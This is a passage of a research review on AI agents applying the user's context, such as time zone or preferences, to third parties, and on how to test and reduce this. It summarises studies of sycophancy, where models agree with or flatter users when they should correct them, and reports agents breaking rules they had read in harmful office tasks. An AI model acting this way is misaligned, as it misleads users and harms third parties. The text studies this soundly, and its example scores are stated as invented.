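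The reasoning versions of two models applied more preferences of both kinds and also scored higher on IFBench, a separate test that Yoon and colleagues used to compare how well models follow instructions. This is another sign that models read preferences as orders. If they do, models that follow orders better should also apply more preferences where they don't belong, such as a preference for jokes in a letter to the tax office. But the comparison covers only two model families, and reasoning may change other things too.

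The researchers suggest that nicknames and emojis got into so many letters because models may treat them as simple instructions about expression. An instruction to sign a letter "Rambo" is easier to follow than one to adopt a comedian's view of one's rental history.

This explanation is much weaker for context other than stored preferences. "Account time zone: Eastern" is hard to mistake for a request to schedule everyone's calls in Eastern time. Even for preferences, reminders helped little in tests by Feng and colleagues and by Lu and colleagues.

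A user's profile can also influence a model even when it contains no obvious instruction. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) studied *sycophancy*, which they define as agreeing with a user when the model should correct, qualify or resist what the user says. They gave 14 models messages that invited sycophancy. Putting a one-paragraph description of the user directly before the message raised the rate of sycophancy by 6.97 percentage points on average. The rate rose in every model, by 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini.

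A description of some other person made little difference, so the models weren't just reacting to the presence of a profile. The user's profile also had less effect, adding only 3.87 points, when a long, unrelated conversation about maths and science separated it from the message. This could matter for agents, whose prompts may put the user's profile near the task while the customer's address is somewhere in a mailbox. But the experiment measured agreement with users and involved no third party, so it is only indirect evidence about calls and letters.

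### Whose approval counts in training

Developers usually train a language model in stages. It first learns to predict text, then learns from examples of good answers, a stage called *supervised fine-tuning*. In *preference training*, people or other models compare several answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they favour. The person who compares the answers is usually a user or someone standing in for one, not a recipient such as the tax official who would read the letter.

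*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) gives an example of a reward that comes from users. Meta trained a model on a million conversations, 100,000 of which included a "love" reaction, to predict when people would give its assistant's messages that reaction. The replies the model scored highly were often warm farewells, and it was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones. If someone had asked the assistant for a letter to a landlord, any "love" would have come from that person, not the landlord.

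Other datasets use raters who stand in for the person making the request. Bhattacharjee and colleagues explain that the paid raters for Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves.

The scores often come from the user's side. That this causes wrong-party errors is still a hypothesis, because no published experiment seems to have changed who gave the reward and then measured how an agent treated third parties. The closest research is on sycophancy.

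Some of that research involves people other than the user. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether something they did was wrong. On average, eight models cleared the poster in 42% of the cases where the forum had blamed them. One poster had left bags of rubbish on a tree branch because a park had no bins, and GPT-4o called their intention to clean up "commendable".

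*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) describes a stricter version of this test, in which a model receives each person's account of the same quarrel. If it tells both people that they did nothing wrong, its verdict depends on who is asking. This resembles wrong-party error, since the other person's side doesn't influence the verdict. But the model is only talking to the user about the quarrel, and hasn't done anything to the other person.

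*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did. It argues that developers can make this sycophancy worse by optimising models for users' immediate approval.

The preference data give this argument only modest support. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that people preferred the more agreeable of two answers in 35.5% of HH-RLHF comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries. Some of this preference for agreement came from cases in which the user was right and the model should have agreed.

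They also tested what happens when a model does the judging. They had Claude Opus write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The request didn't mention sycophancy, but the rules for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views", and those for social harmony favoured avoiding corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on 20 such sets of rules and on their opposites.

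After 1,000 training steps, the copies trained to emphasise these values agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time, compared with 36.93% for the copies trained on the opposites. The difference went the same way for all 20 values, so the grading rules had a real effect. But the difference was only 2.95 percentage points, even though the researchers had picked values especially likely to produce one.

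Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) provide the main evidence against the reward explanation in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three open models on three benchmarks, which gave nine comparisons of a model before and after preference training. In all nine, the sycophancy score before preference training was at least 92% of the score afterwards. Preference training raised the score in four comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other five.

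This doesn't completely rule out rewards as a cause. Leading commercial models that had been through preference training wrote many of the example answers for the earlier stage, so the three models may have picked up the effect from those answers. The three models are also small, with at most 8 billion parameters. In all three families' preference data, the chosen answers scored higher for sycophancy than the rejected ones on a measure taken from the models' internal activity.

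Sycophancy might also arise without any special reward. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) links it to the way models ordinarily revise their answers when new text appears in the prompt. An agent might likewise give the user's context too much weight because the prompt contains so much of it.

There is also reason to doubt the reward explanation for the letters in particular. A rater who imagines having asked for a letter to the IRS would probably reject one signed "Rambo", because it does the sender no good. Rewards based on the user's perspective should fail to correct mainly the errors a user can't see, such as *halb sechs* in a German message or New York's overtime rules in a letter to California. Yet the models made many errors that any user would notice.

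Yoon and colleagues suggest a narrower version that avoids this difficulty. Training for personalisation may reward a model for following preferences but give it few examples of when to hold back. A model trained this way would learn to joke with the user, for example, and would then also joke with the tax office. They didn't test this explanation.

### Starting from one's own point of view

People also make mistakes about what others see and know. In *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment* (2004), Epley, Keysar and colleagues proposed that we start from our own view and adjust it step by step until the result seems plausible. We often stop too soon, so our estimate stays too close to our own view. In their experiments, people relied more on their own view under time pressure and less when they were paid for accuracy. They also took longer to say that someone else would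 see a thing differently than to say that the person would see it the same way.

For an agent, the anchor would be the principal's context. But the comparison doesn't fit every case. Someone who adjusts too little should end up between the two points of view, but the 6 a.m. call shows no adjustment from the user's clock. GPT-5.2's letters fit better because the model often dropped the comedian's perspective or the newsletter layout but kept the nickname.

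Keysar and colleagues introduced a well-known test of this, the *director task*, in 2000. A participant and a director sit on opposite sides of a grid of slots, some of which the director can't see into. The director asks for "the small candle". The smallest candle is in a slot hidden from the director, so the director must mean a larger one that both can see. Adults still sometimes reach for the hidden candle.

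In *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) gave a similar task to models that take images as well as text. The director faces the model across a table of numbered blocks, and a partition hides the largest block from the director. The director says "move the largest block", and the model states which one it will move. When asked only this, five of six GPT models chose the hidden block in at most 7% of replies.

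The researchers then added an opening question, "Which numbered blocks can the director see?" The models mostly answered it correctly, but all six now chose the hidden block more often, by 12 to 88 percentage points. The effect was 17 points for Qwen3.8-27B and undetectable for two other models. GPT-6 Astra, which the researchers tested only with the extra question, chose the hidden block twice in 800 replies.

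Guo and colleagues think that models ignore the director's view after being asked about it because they take the next question to be about their own view. Qwen3.8-27B's reasoning text supports this, since it stated that the director couldn't see the hidden block in 318 of the 334 cases where the model chose that block. Asking "Which number does the director want you to move?" made the six GPT models choose the hidden block less often. When the prompt also stated that the director didn't know about the hidden blocks and wasn't referring to them, fewer than 1% of replies reported the director's view correctly but chose the wrong block.

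These models could work out what the director saw but misunderstood the request, rather like the models that wrote the letters. The roles differ, though, because the director gives the orders, like a principal, and the competing view is the model's own. In a wrong-party error, the principal's view displaces someone else's.

Other models fail at an earlier step. *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 103 models on a benchmark called FlipSet. A picture shows a card with characters such as "81" and a toy monkey on the far side, and the model has to choose what the monkey sees. The options are "18" (the correct answer), "81" (what the camera sees) and two other wrong answers.

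On average, the models were right 8.96% of the time, well below the 25% expected from guessing. They gave the camera's view in 75.88% of all answers, which is about 83% of their errors. The paper's abstract and introduction describe the 75.88% as a share of errors, but its results section gives it as a share of all answers, and the five categories of answer add up to 100% only if that is correct.

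To find the cause, Wang and colleagues tested two skills in 24 of the models, separately and together. The models recognised that the monkey's view was different 90.4% of the time, but mentally rotated the characters correctly only 26.1% of the time, barely better than guessing. They scored 10.3% when they had to do both. So most of them could detect that the monkey saw something else but couldn't work out what it was. The researchers argue that the models also have trouble combining the two skills, since 22 of the 24 did worse on the combined task than their separate scores would predict.

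However, the answer key rotates the characters 180 degrees, as if the card lay flat between the monkey and the camera. The card actually stands upright with the monkey behind it, so the monkey would see a blank back or, if the card were transparent, a mirror image. Rotating and mirroring both turn "81" into "18", but rotating turns "q" into "b" and mirroring turns it into "p", so a model that answered "p" was marked wrong. This makes the accuracy figures doubtful, but "q" is wrong under either method.

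Visual perspective-taking is only an analogy here, and neither study shows how an agent writes an email. Addressing a tax official politely doesn't require mental rotation. FlipSet also tested only open models with at most 90 billion parameters, many of which are now old.

A study of negotiation comes closer, because it uses only text. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mind or Message?*, had pairs of agents negotiate over five issues, with each side's priorities hidden from the other. They then gave another model the transcripts and a table of its own interests, and asked it which issue mattered most to one of the negotiators. The model was right 66.6% of the time when its table matched the negotiator's priorities, and 51.6% when the table was inverted. The transcripts were identical in both cases, so the model's own interests had affected its answers.

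The reader's "self" in this experiment was text in the prompt, as a user's profile is. If an agent handles the profile in the same way, it will look perceptive when the user and his father both like tea, but it will send the father coffee when only the user likes coffee. Other details mattered less. Rewriting the negotiator's messages in a more assertive or more accommodating tone changed accuracy by 5.3 points, and calling the negotiator senior or junior made no difference. However, the experiment used only one model as the reader. The prompt also presented the interests as the reader's own, whereas an agent's profile is presented as somebody else's, and the reader only had to report its judgments, not act on them.

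### Observations that would separate the explanations

The four explanations predict different results when a researcher changes one thing and leaves the rest of the task alone.

| Explanation | What to change | Expected result if it is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Put the third party's time zone, diet or norms beside the user's | The errors nearly disappear |
| Preferences read as instructions | State that the stored notes describe the user and are not orders | Errors with preferences fall sharply, and errors with time zones or law hardly change |
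| Rewards from the user's side | Train one copy of a model on scores from the user's side and another on scores from the recipient's | The copy with user-side scores makes more errors |
| Weak perspective-taking | Supply all the facts and ask what the third party would need or prefer | The model gets the answer wrong |

The question about the third party belongs in a separate conversation, because the director study found that asking it first can change what the model does next. If the model says in that separate conversation that the official would dislike the jokes, but still puts jokes in the letter, it can work out what the official would think but isn't using that ability when it writes.

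For the letters, the existing results favour the idea that models read preferences as instructions, but they don't settle it. The two extra sentences may have made the models treat the preferences as optional, or their mention of the task's norms may have prompted the models to think about the reader for the first time. Testing a sentence that says the notes are descriptions but doesn't mention norms would help separate these two effects.

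The reward explanation takes the most resources to test, because it requires training models. Researchers could start with a less demanding test, in which the version from each training stage of the open models that Yang and colleagues used writes the letters to officials. If misapplied preferences became much more common after preference training, that would be the first direct evidence that rewards contribute to the error. If they were already common after supervised fine-tuning, it would make more sense to investigate the example answers.

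## How to test whether an agent uses the right person's context

Nobody seems to have published a test designed to measure wrong-party error. Even the letters to officials went only to recipients for whom a formal style was appropriate. A better test would vary the principal and the recipient separately. The design described here is illustrative, and no agent has taken the test. The example scores are invented.

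### Pairs of cases

The researcher starts with one detail, such as the hour of a call, and one instruction: "Call the customer at 9 tomorrow about her order." In the matched case, the user and the customer both live in New York. In the mismatched case, the customer lives in Los Angeles. The names, wording, tools and order of facts in the prompt stay the same, so only the customer's location should affect the call.

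Before running anything, the researcher writes down what each possible result would mean. In the mismatched case, a call at 9 a.m. Pacific is right and a call at 9 a.m. Eastern follows the principal. A call at 3 a.m. Pacific is wrong in another way, probably because the agent subtracted three hours when it should have added them. (FlipSet's separate category for the camera's view served the same purpose.)

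The choice of locations matters because a calculation error can look like a wrong-party error. Arizona doesn't use daylight saving time, so Phoenix has the same time as Los Angeles in summer but is an hour ahead in winter. If a user in Los Angeles has a customer in Phoenix, an agent that forgets this in January will call at 9 a.m. Los Angeles time while trying to call at 9 a.m. the customer's time. Errors of this kind are well documented. *Around the World in 24 Hours* (2025) examined 200 wrong answers by Llama 3 70B, an older model, and found that 48.2% used the wrong UTC offset for at least one place. *TCP* (2025) describes a model that read Central European Time as UTC+2, which is correct only for Central European Summer Time. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) lists errors that models still make, such as mishandling Nepal's offset of five hours and 45 minutes. If the two people are three hours apart,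 a calculation error is less likely to match the user's local time by coincidence.

General error categories won't separate these cases. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a test of agents on business software, has a category that includes time-zone confusion and another for guessed defaults. The 6 a.m. call could fit either category, but neither records whose time zone the agent used.

In half of the mismatched cases, the user should be in Los Angeles and the customer in New York. Otherwise, an agent that uses Eastern time for everyone would appear to be applying its New York users' time zone to their customers.

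The test also needs tasks where the agent should use the user's time zone, such as "Call me at 9 tomorrow and tell me what the customer said." An agent that has learned to always use the third party's time zone will get these wrong. The table shows how four simple agents would do on the mismatched cases.

| Agent | Customer's clock should govern | User's clock should govern |
|---|---|---|
| Always uses the user's clock | 0% | 100% |
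| Always uses the customer's clock | 100% | 0% |
| Always uses Eastern time | 50% | 50% |
| Chooses the right clock each time | 100% | 100% |

*Share of calls at the right hour, if half of the users are in New York and half in Los Angeles.*

If the test has equal numbers of both kinds of task, the first three agents would all average 50%, even though they need different fixes. The researcher should therefore report the two columns separately.

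### How a high score can hide the error

Imagine an agent that takes 100 matched and 100 mismatched cases in which the customer's clock should govern. It gets 90 of the matched cases right. In the mismatched cases, it gets 55 right, follows the user's clock in 35 and makes some other error in 10. Its *wrong-party rate* is the share of these mismatched cases in which it followed the principal:

$$\text{wrong-party rate} = \frac{35}{100} = 35\%$$

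Now suppose the same agent takes an ordinary test in which 90% of the cases are matched, perhaps because most users in the data call people nearby. Its overall accuracy would be

$$0.9 \times 90\% + 0.1 \times 55\% = 86.5\%$$

The agent uses the wrong person's clock in about a third of the cases where it matters, yet most people would be satisfied with its overall score. A second agent that got 85% right in both kinds of case would rank below the first. Even an agent that failed every mismatched case would score 81%.

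The matched cases don't show that the first agent ever considered the customer. If it uses the customer's clock 55% of the time, uses the user's clock 35% of the time and makes some other error 10% of the time, it will get 90% of the matched cases right, because both clocks give the right hour in those cases.

The drop in accuracy from 90% to 55% can't replace the wrong-party rate either, because it also depends on other errors. The drop is 35 points, matching the wrong-party rate, only because the agent makes 10 other errors in each set. If it had followed the user in 25 mismatched cases and miscalculated in 20, the drop would be the same, but the wrong-party rate would be 25%. Distant time zones require more arithmetic, so some extra miscalculations are likely.

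*JuICE* (2026) shows how an overall score can mislead. It tested whether models could find sentences with cultural or linguistic errors in longer texts where most sentences were fine. Claude Opus 4.7 classified 85% of the sentences correctly but caught only 24% of the faulty ones.

The number of mismatched cases also limits how precisely anyone can measure the rate of wrong-party errors. With 35 errors in 100 independent cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 26% to 45%. With 4 errors in 10 cases, it could plausibly be from 17% to 69%. A hundred rewordings of the New York and Los Angeles case would give less information than a hundred different situations, because an agent may handle all the rewordings the same way.

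Each case also needs several runs. In *BARC-Bench*, Li, Luu and colleagues (2026) ran agents five times on each of 110 ordinary office requests that could be carried out harmfully. One was to book a meeting about an employee's poor performance without announcing the reason on the company calendar. DeepSeek V4 Pro avoided harm at least once on 51.8% of the tasks, but all five times on only 9.1%. GPT-6 Astra did best, avoiding harm all five times on 72.7%. An agent that chooses the right hour for a phone call four times out of five will still wake a customer about once a week if it calls her every working day.

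### How hard the context is to find

An agent may do well when the instruction includes where the customer lives but fail when it has to find out. Testing at four levels of difficulty would show where the agent begins to fail.

| The customer's time zone | What the agent has | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | The instruction says she lives in Los Angeles | Call at 9 a.m. Pacific |
| Must be looked up | Her address is in the order history | Find the address, then call at 9 a.m. Pacific |
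| Must be inferred | She wrote to the New York user, "I'm three hours behind you" | Work out the zone, then call at 9 a.m. Pacific |
| Cannot be known | It has only her name and a mobile number | Ask the user |

If the agent still uses the user's time zone when the instruction gives the customer's location, missing information can't be the cause. When the agent has to look up the address, the researcher should also record whether it opened the order history, because agents often find the relevant fact and then don't use it. GPT-6 Astra caused harm at least once on 30 of the office tasks. Li and colleagues inspected one failure from each of these tasks, and in 15 the model had read the rule that should have stopped it and broken it. It never failed to find an explicitly stated rule.

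When the time zone can't be known, a lucky guess shouldn't count as correct. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) offer a way to score agents on asking for missing information. They took 300 programming and database tasks, removed or obscured three to five necessary pieces of information in each, and gave the agents a tool for asking a simulated person. Given three attempts per task, four models from early 2026 solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks with full information, but only 5% to 39% when they had to ask for what was missing.

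Their score, Ask-F1, combines *precision*, the share of questions that were relevant, with *recall*, the share of gaps that the agent asked about:

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

In a test of 100 calls, there might be 25 where the agent can't know the customer's time zone without asking. If it asks in 40 calls, including 20 of those 25, its precision is 50%, its recall is 80% and its Ask-F1 is about 62%. An agent that always asks has perfect recall but only 25% precision, so it scores 40%, and one that never asks scores zero. The score doesn't reflect how much harm each mistake does, though, and an unnecessary question does less harm than waking someone at 6 a.m.

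### PiSAs and privacy within a team

Two existing environments are good starting points because they already contain several people with different information. One, *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026), is about privacy among colleagues. It has 265 scenarios in which a team shares an AI system and one member needs a decision, such as whether a hospital patient can go home. Colleagues hold the relevant facts, mixed with facts that shouldn't affect the decision or that only some of them are allowed to see.

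Every fact has one label for whether the system should use it for the task and another for which people may have access to it. To schedule a meeting, for example, the system needs the fact that a colleague is busy from 10 to 11, but not the fact that the reason is a medical appointment.

The researchers tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in three arrangements. In the first, one agent could see everything. In the second, each person had an agent, and the agents communicated through a coordinator. In the third, each person's agent wrote to the others directly.

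| Arrangement | Unsuitable facts passed on | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| One agent for everybody | 36.8% | 71.9% |
| Separate agents with a coordinator | 26.4% | 48.9% |
| Separate agents in direct contact | 19.0% | 53.4% |

*Averages over the eight models, calculated from the results of Gupta and colleagues. The first figure counts a fact if the system passed it on in any of three runs.*

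Separating the agents protected privacy but led to worse decisions, partly because the agents gathered fewer of the facts they needed. In every arrangement, at least 79.6% of runs leaked something or missed a necessary fact. When one agent served everybody, GPT-5.6 Sol passed on only 0.2% of the personal facts that were plainly unrelated to the task, but 42.9% of those that looked relevant and weren't. A wrong-party test should therefore use distractions that look relevant, such as the user's time zone when the task involves a phone call, rather than obviously irrelevant ones such as his shoe size.

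Gupta and colleagues' method for generating scenarios is the most useful part of their work to borrow. They fix the rules that determine the correct decision, then vary the facts and who holds them. A researcher could add a third label to each fact to mark which detail of the action it should settle. Without that label, the scores can't show wrong-party errors, because a system could keep every secret and still propose a meeting at 6 a.m. in someone's time zone or write to her in the wrong language.

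### CalBench and private calendars

*CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests scheduling. Each of five agents manages one person's calendar, which the other agents can't see. The agents send messages and move existing appointments to arrange five meetings, one after another, each with three of the five people. A program builds every task around a solution known to be possible, and a solver finds the solution that disrupts people least.

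Seven models took part in 90 tasks. In half of the tasks, every errand was equally disruptive to move, and the models scheduled between 77% and 93% of their meetings. In the other half, some errands were more disruptive to move than others, and the models scheduled between 77% and 84%. On these tasks, GPT-5.4 Mini and Llama 4 Maverick both scheduled about 77%, but GPT-5.4 Mini caused about six times as much unnecessary disruption. It also shared the burden least evenly, perhaps because it rarely told the other agents what its own person would find disruptive.

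The calendars use numbered slots that mean the same thing to everyone, so no agent can use the wrong time zone. But a researcher could give the slots local times. Slot 3 might be 9 a.m. for someone in New York and 6 a.m. for someone in Los Angeles, with a large penalty for meetings that wake people up. The solver could still find the best schedule. The existing measure of how evenly the agents share the burden would also help with regular calls between distant cities, where somebody always has to take an awkward hour.

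Everyone in these tasks also has an agent that can object to a bad time, whereas the customer in Los Angeles has none. To test her situation, a researcher would have to remove the other person's agent and let the user's agent consult that person's calendar.

### Who decides what is right

A test can check the hour of a call against a time-zone database, and legal details against legislation. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), for example, uses legislation to check whether agents' tool calls would break EU law. But it covers only EU law, so an agent that applied EU law everywhere could still do well. A test of whether an agent uses the right person's context would need cases from at least two jurisdictions, including some in which the principal's law governs.

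The best source for preferences is the person who will receive the result. Researchers could recruit pairs of relatives, have one ask an agent to buy a present for the other, and ask the recipient which of several purchases they would like. This costs more than inventing a recipient, and people may be too polite to complain about a relative's present. Recipients also can't settle every question. When an agent works for a seller, the buyer can say which language she reads, but her opinion of the price isn't the right answer for the agent.

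Checking social norms often requires people who know the recipient's setting. *JuICE* used 44 native speakers from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. In *ExCAM* (2026), annotators who didn't know a culture checked reliable websites. Websites may be enough to confirm the date of a holiday, but they are a poor way to find out whether a refusal sounds rude. The researchers' own background matters too. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they and their reviewers mostly worked in the United States, so the office norms they used may be American.

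Local people also disagree with one another. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, studied situations in which one person's preference conflicts with the norm where the other person lives. In one situation, a visitor from Niger at an American restaurant can tip 15% to 20% or round the bill to the nearest dollar. The researchers also varied which of the two people wanted to follow the norm, which is close to changing one person at a time. When 200 people in five countries judged such situations, they agreed least about their own country. The models tested, most of them small, could often match the majority's choice but were poor at identifying which situations divided people, with a best correlation of 0.24.

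A single correct label would hide this disagreement. *GENDIS* (2026), a study of comments about gender from India, Kenya and Nigeria, kept "unsure" and "no majority" as possible results. It also warns that small local panels can't fully represent a country. A wrong-party test could also allow those two results and calculate its error rate only from cases with clear answers, as Yoon and colleagues did.

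The contested cases can still show whom an agent favours. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that when two sources of instructions conflict and neither is designated as correct, a test measures bias rather than accuracy. For a call between San Francisco and Bengaluru, the researcher could count how often each person gets the evening slot, then swap their cities and count again. If the user gets the better hour every time, the agent favours its principal, though the test doesn't show whether it should.

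### Guessing from a name or a country

A test can accidentally reward stereotyping. If the only clue to a customer's location is the name Kenji, and the expected answer is Japan, the agent gets credit for a guess that would be wrong for a Kenji who lives in Leeds. Names are weak evidence even of nationality. *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names* (2026) gives the example of "Lee", which is common in Korea, China, Vietnam and English-speaking countries.

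Models sometimes guess a person's culture from their name. In *Presumed Cultural Identity*, Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025) gave models a user's first name, drawn from 900 names across 30 cultures, and asked general questions about topics such as food and clothes. Many names, especially Japanese and Korean ones, led models to make suggestions from one presumed culture. When several cultures shared a name, the suggestions often came from the culture with the most data. Users called Jun got Japanese suggestions 19.5% of the time, Chinese ones 10.1% and Filipino ones 2.8%. The study tested users' own names, but an agent could make the same guess about a stranger who emails the user.

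The remedy is to vary the name and the location separately by testing both Kenji and Emma in Osaka and in Leeds, which makes four cases. The time zone the agent uses should depend only on the city. An agent that moves the call because of the name has stereotyped the customer. This error needs its own category because it comes from neither the principal's context nor a mistake in arithmetic.

An agent that knows a person's country may still misjudge which social norms that person follows. A test case could be a manager in Osaka whose past emails are short, in English and signed with her first name. The agent should learn from those emails how she likes people to write to her, but it would then fail a test whose answer key was based on "Japanese business etiquette". The test should also give the same fact in several ways, such as an address, a signature or a sentence in an email. The title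 of *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) states the risk of using only one type of cue.

### When a model marks the answers

A program can check the hour of a call, but researchers often use another model to grade letters. How well this works depends on what the model has to judge. In *The Culture Within* (2026), model judges decided whether a response followed a documented norm, and people agreed with them about 86% of the time. The judges in *JuICE* had to find errors without such a norm, and even the best missed more than half of the errors native speakers had found. They were worst at noticing missing cultural context.

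Agreement between a model judge and a person can also vary across criteria within one marking scheme, so reporting only one criterion can make the judge look more reliable than it is. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) compared a model's scores with a person's on four criteria. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement was 0.83 on one criterion but only about 0.1 on two others, where the model's average scores were roughly ten times the person's.

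In a wrong-party test, a judge with American habits may miss the error when an American user's agent writes to Osaka in an American style, but will notice when a Japanese user's agent writes to New York in a Japanese style. If the true wrong-party rate is 35% in both directions and the judge misses half of the errors in letters to Osaka, the measured rate will be 17.5% for American users and 35% for Japanese users. Swapping the two people would reveal this gap but not its cause, because the agent might really make fewer of these errors in letters to Osaka. To find the cause, readers in both cities would have to mark a sample of the letters.

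Testers can also give the judge an easier task, as in the study of letters to officials. For the email to Osaka, people who know the manager's emails could decide that the agent should use her first name. The judge would then only have to check whether it did.

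## Training and design that could reduce the error

No published study seems to have set out to reduce wrong-party error. Researchers have tested remedies for related problems, such as vague instructions, misused memories and privacy leaks, and developers could adapt some of them. Developers can change an agent's tools, memory, prompt or the model itself. It is easiest to start with the tools because changing them requires no retraining.

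### Required fields and ordinary code

An agent places a call by filling in a form that a developer has defined. If the form asks only for a number and a time, nothing stops the agent from converting "9" with the user's time zone. The developer can add more fields and make them compulsory. Tool definitions already allow this. In a tool for questioning the user, which *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) prints in full, the agent has to fill in the question, while background information is optional. A calling tool could have these required fields:

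| Field | Entry for the call to Los Angeles |
|---|---|
| Hour | 9:00 |
| Whose clock | The customer's |
| Time zone | America/Los_Angeles |
| Source of the time zone | Delivery address in the order history |

Ordinary code can then convert the hour more reliably than a language model and return "9 a.m. in Los Angeles, noon in New York". It can also hold any call that would ring before 8 a.m. in the recipient's time zone until the user confirms the hour.

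The agent could still enter the user's time zone as the customer's. The last field makes this easier to catch, since code can reject the user's account settings as a source. The form also has to accept "unknown", or the agent will have to invent a value. *GIST-CMTF* (2026) describes a stricter design, in which the system offers the agent a clarification step instead of the external tool when the goal is ambiguous or necessary information is missing. An agent built this way couldn't place the call until it had the customer's time zone.

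A letter-writing tool could ask for the reader's language in the same way. A field for jurisdiction is harder to design, because the agent may reach the wrong conclusion about which law applies. For the broken lamp, the form should ask for facts, such as where the buyer lives and whether she bought the lamp for private use. Code can apply a simple rule, such as permitted calling hours, and the agent or a lawyer can handle the rest.

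Some evidence suggests that a structured check before acting helps with privacy. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* describes PrivacyChecker, which lists each piece of information an agent is about to share, along with its sender, recipient and subject, and decides whether to allow it. It reduced GPT-4o's leakage from 33.06% to 8.32% on PrivacyLens, a benchmark that checks whether an assistant's final action, such as an email, reveals something sensitive. In a live version of the benchmark, where OpenAI's o3 used real tools, leakage fell from 24.3% to 6.7% with two tools and from 28.6% to 16.7% with three. Developers can put the check in the prompt, inside a tool or in front of the agent's actions. A similar check could list each detail of an email and whose context it came from, but nobody seems to have tried this.

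### Looking it up, asking or stating an assumption

An agent that has to write "unknown" in a field can try to find the answer in several ways.

| Option | When it suits | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Look it up | A record the agent may already read contains the fact | Little time, but the record may be out of date |
| Ask the user | He probably knows, or the decision is his | An interruption, and he may guess wrong about the other person |
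| Ask the third party | Only she knows, such as when she is free | It bothers her, and may spoil a surprise or reveal the user's plans |
| State the assumption | The user will see it in time to correct it | The mistake goes ahead if he doesn't read it |

The agent should check the Los Angeles customer's address first. It should ask the son about his father's diet, since asking the father would reveal the present. Emailing the customer "Would 9 a.m. your time suit you?" is often better than either, because it states the assumption and lets her correct it.

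A simple calculation can help to decide whether a question is worthwhile. Let *p* be the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong, *h* the harm a wrong guess would do and *c* the cost of asking. If the answer would settle the matter, the agent should ask when

$$p \times h > c$$

If there is a 10% chance that the agent has the wrong time zone, and waking a customer is as bad as interrupting the user thirty times, then the expected harm of guessing equals three interruptions. Asking the user takes only one, so the agent should ask. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) takes a similar approach, in which the agent asks only if it expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty and improve its use of tools. This rule doesn't help an agent that never considers that the customer might live elsewhere, because it will treat its guess as certain. A required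 field for the customer's time zone would at least prompt the agent to consider it.

Current models often ask the wrong questions. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 74 computer tasks, first with the original instructions and then with requests in which simulated users put the task in their own words. The average share of requirements the models met fell from 68.9% to 44.1%. The models could ask up to five questions per task, but only 24% of the 609 questions they asked concerned something the user had omitted. Making GPT-6 Astra ask a question wasn't enough to recover the loss. The study tested the users' own requirements rather than information about other people, but the result suggests that "ask if anything is unclear" is a weak instruction because it doesn't specify what to ask about, as "find out which time zone the customer is in" does.

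Training can improve an agent's decisions about when to ask questions. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked a question on 85.6% of vague instructions, and it was right about whether to ask on 83.95% of vague and clear instructions combined. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) describes SAGE-Agent, which estimates how uncertain it is about each input to a tool and avoids redundant questions. Having a model explain its decisions can also help. In *Privacy Reasoning in Ambiguous Contexts*, Yi (2025) used such explanations to identify context missing from decisions about sharing information. Supplying that context raised precision by up to 13.3% and recall by up to 22.3%.

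Operators should be careful about telling an agent not to bother the user. In *LHAW* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked with prompts that described the user's availability differently. It completed 64.9% of the checkpoints when the prompt described a supervisor ready to answer, but 56% when the prompt described a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. Each question helped more with the executive, but the model still completed less of the work. If the task is a phone call, a third party may bear the consequences when the agent doesn't check with the user.

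### Memories grouped by topic or by person

Many assistants put everything they remember about a user into the prompt as one long list. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, tested whether grouping these memories under headings would help. A language model sorted the memories into eleven categories, such as health, employment and finance, without changing their wording. In the most successful version, the model could also create up to two categories of its own, such as travel.

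The researchers tested seven models on 200 cases in which memories from one part of a user's life might affect an answer about another. A case counted as leakage if a judge model scored any of three answers badly enough. In another 100 cases a memory was useful, and the model failed if it didn't use that memory properly.

| What the model received | Leakage | Failure to use a helpful memory |
|---|---|---|
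| One list | 56.2% | 23.3% |
| Memories under flexible headings | about 47% | 20.7% |
| Only memories similar to the request | 24.4% | 71.3% |
| One list and a restrictive prompt | 28.1% | 31.6% |
| Flexible headings and a restrictive prompt | 25.4% | 30.7% |

*Averages over seven models, from Hannoon and colleagues.*

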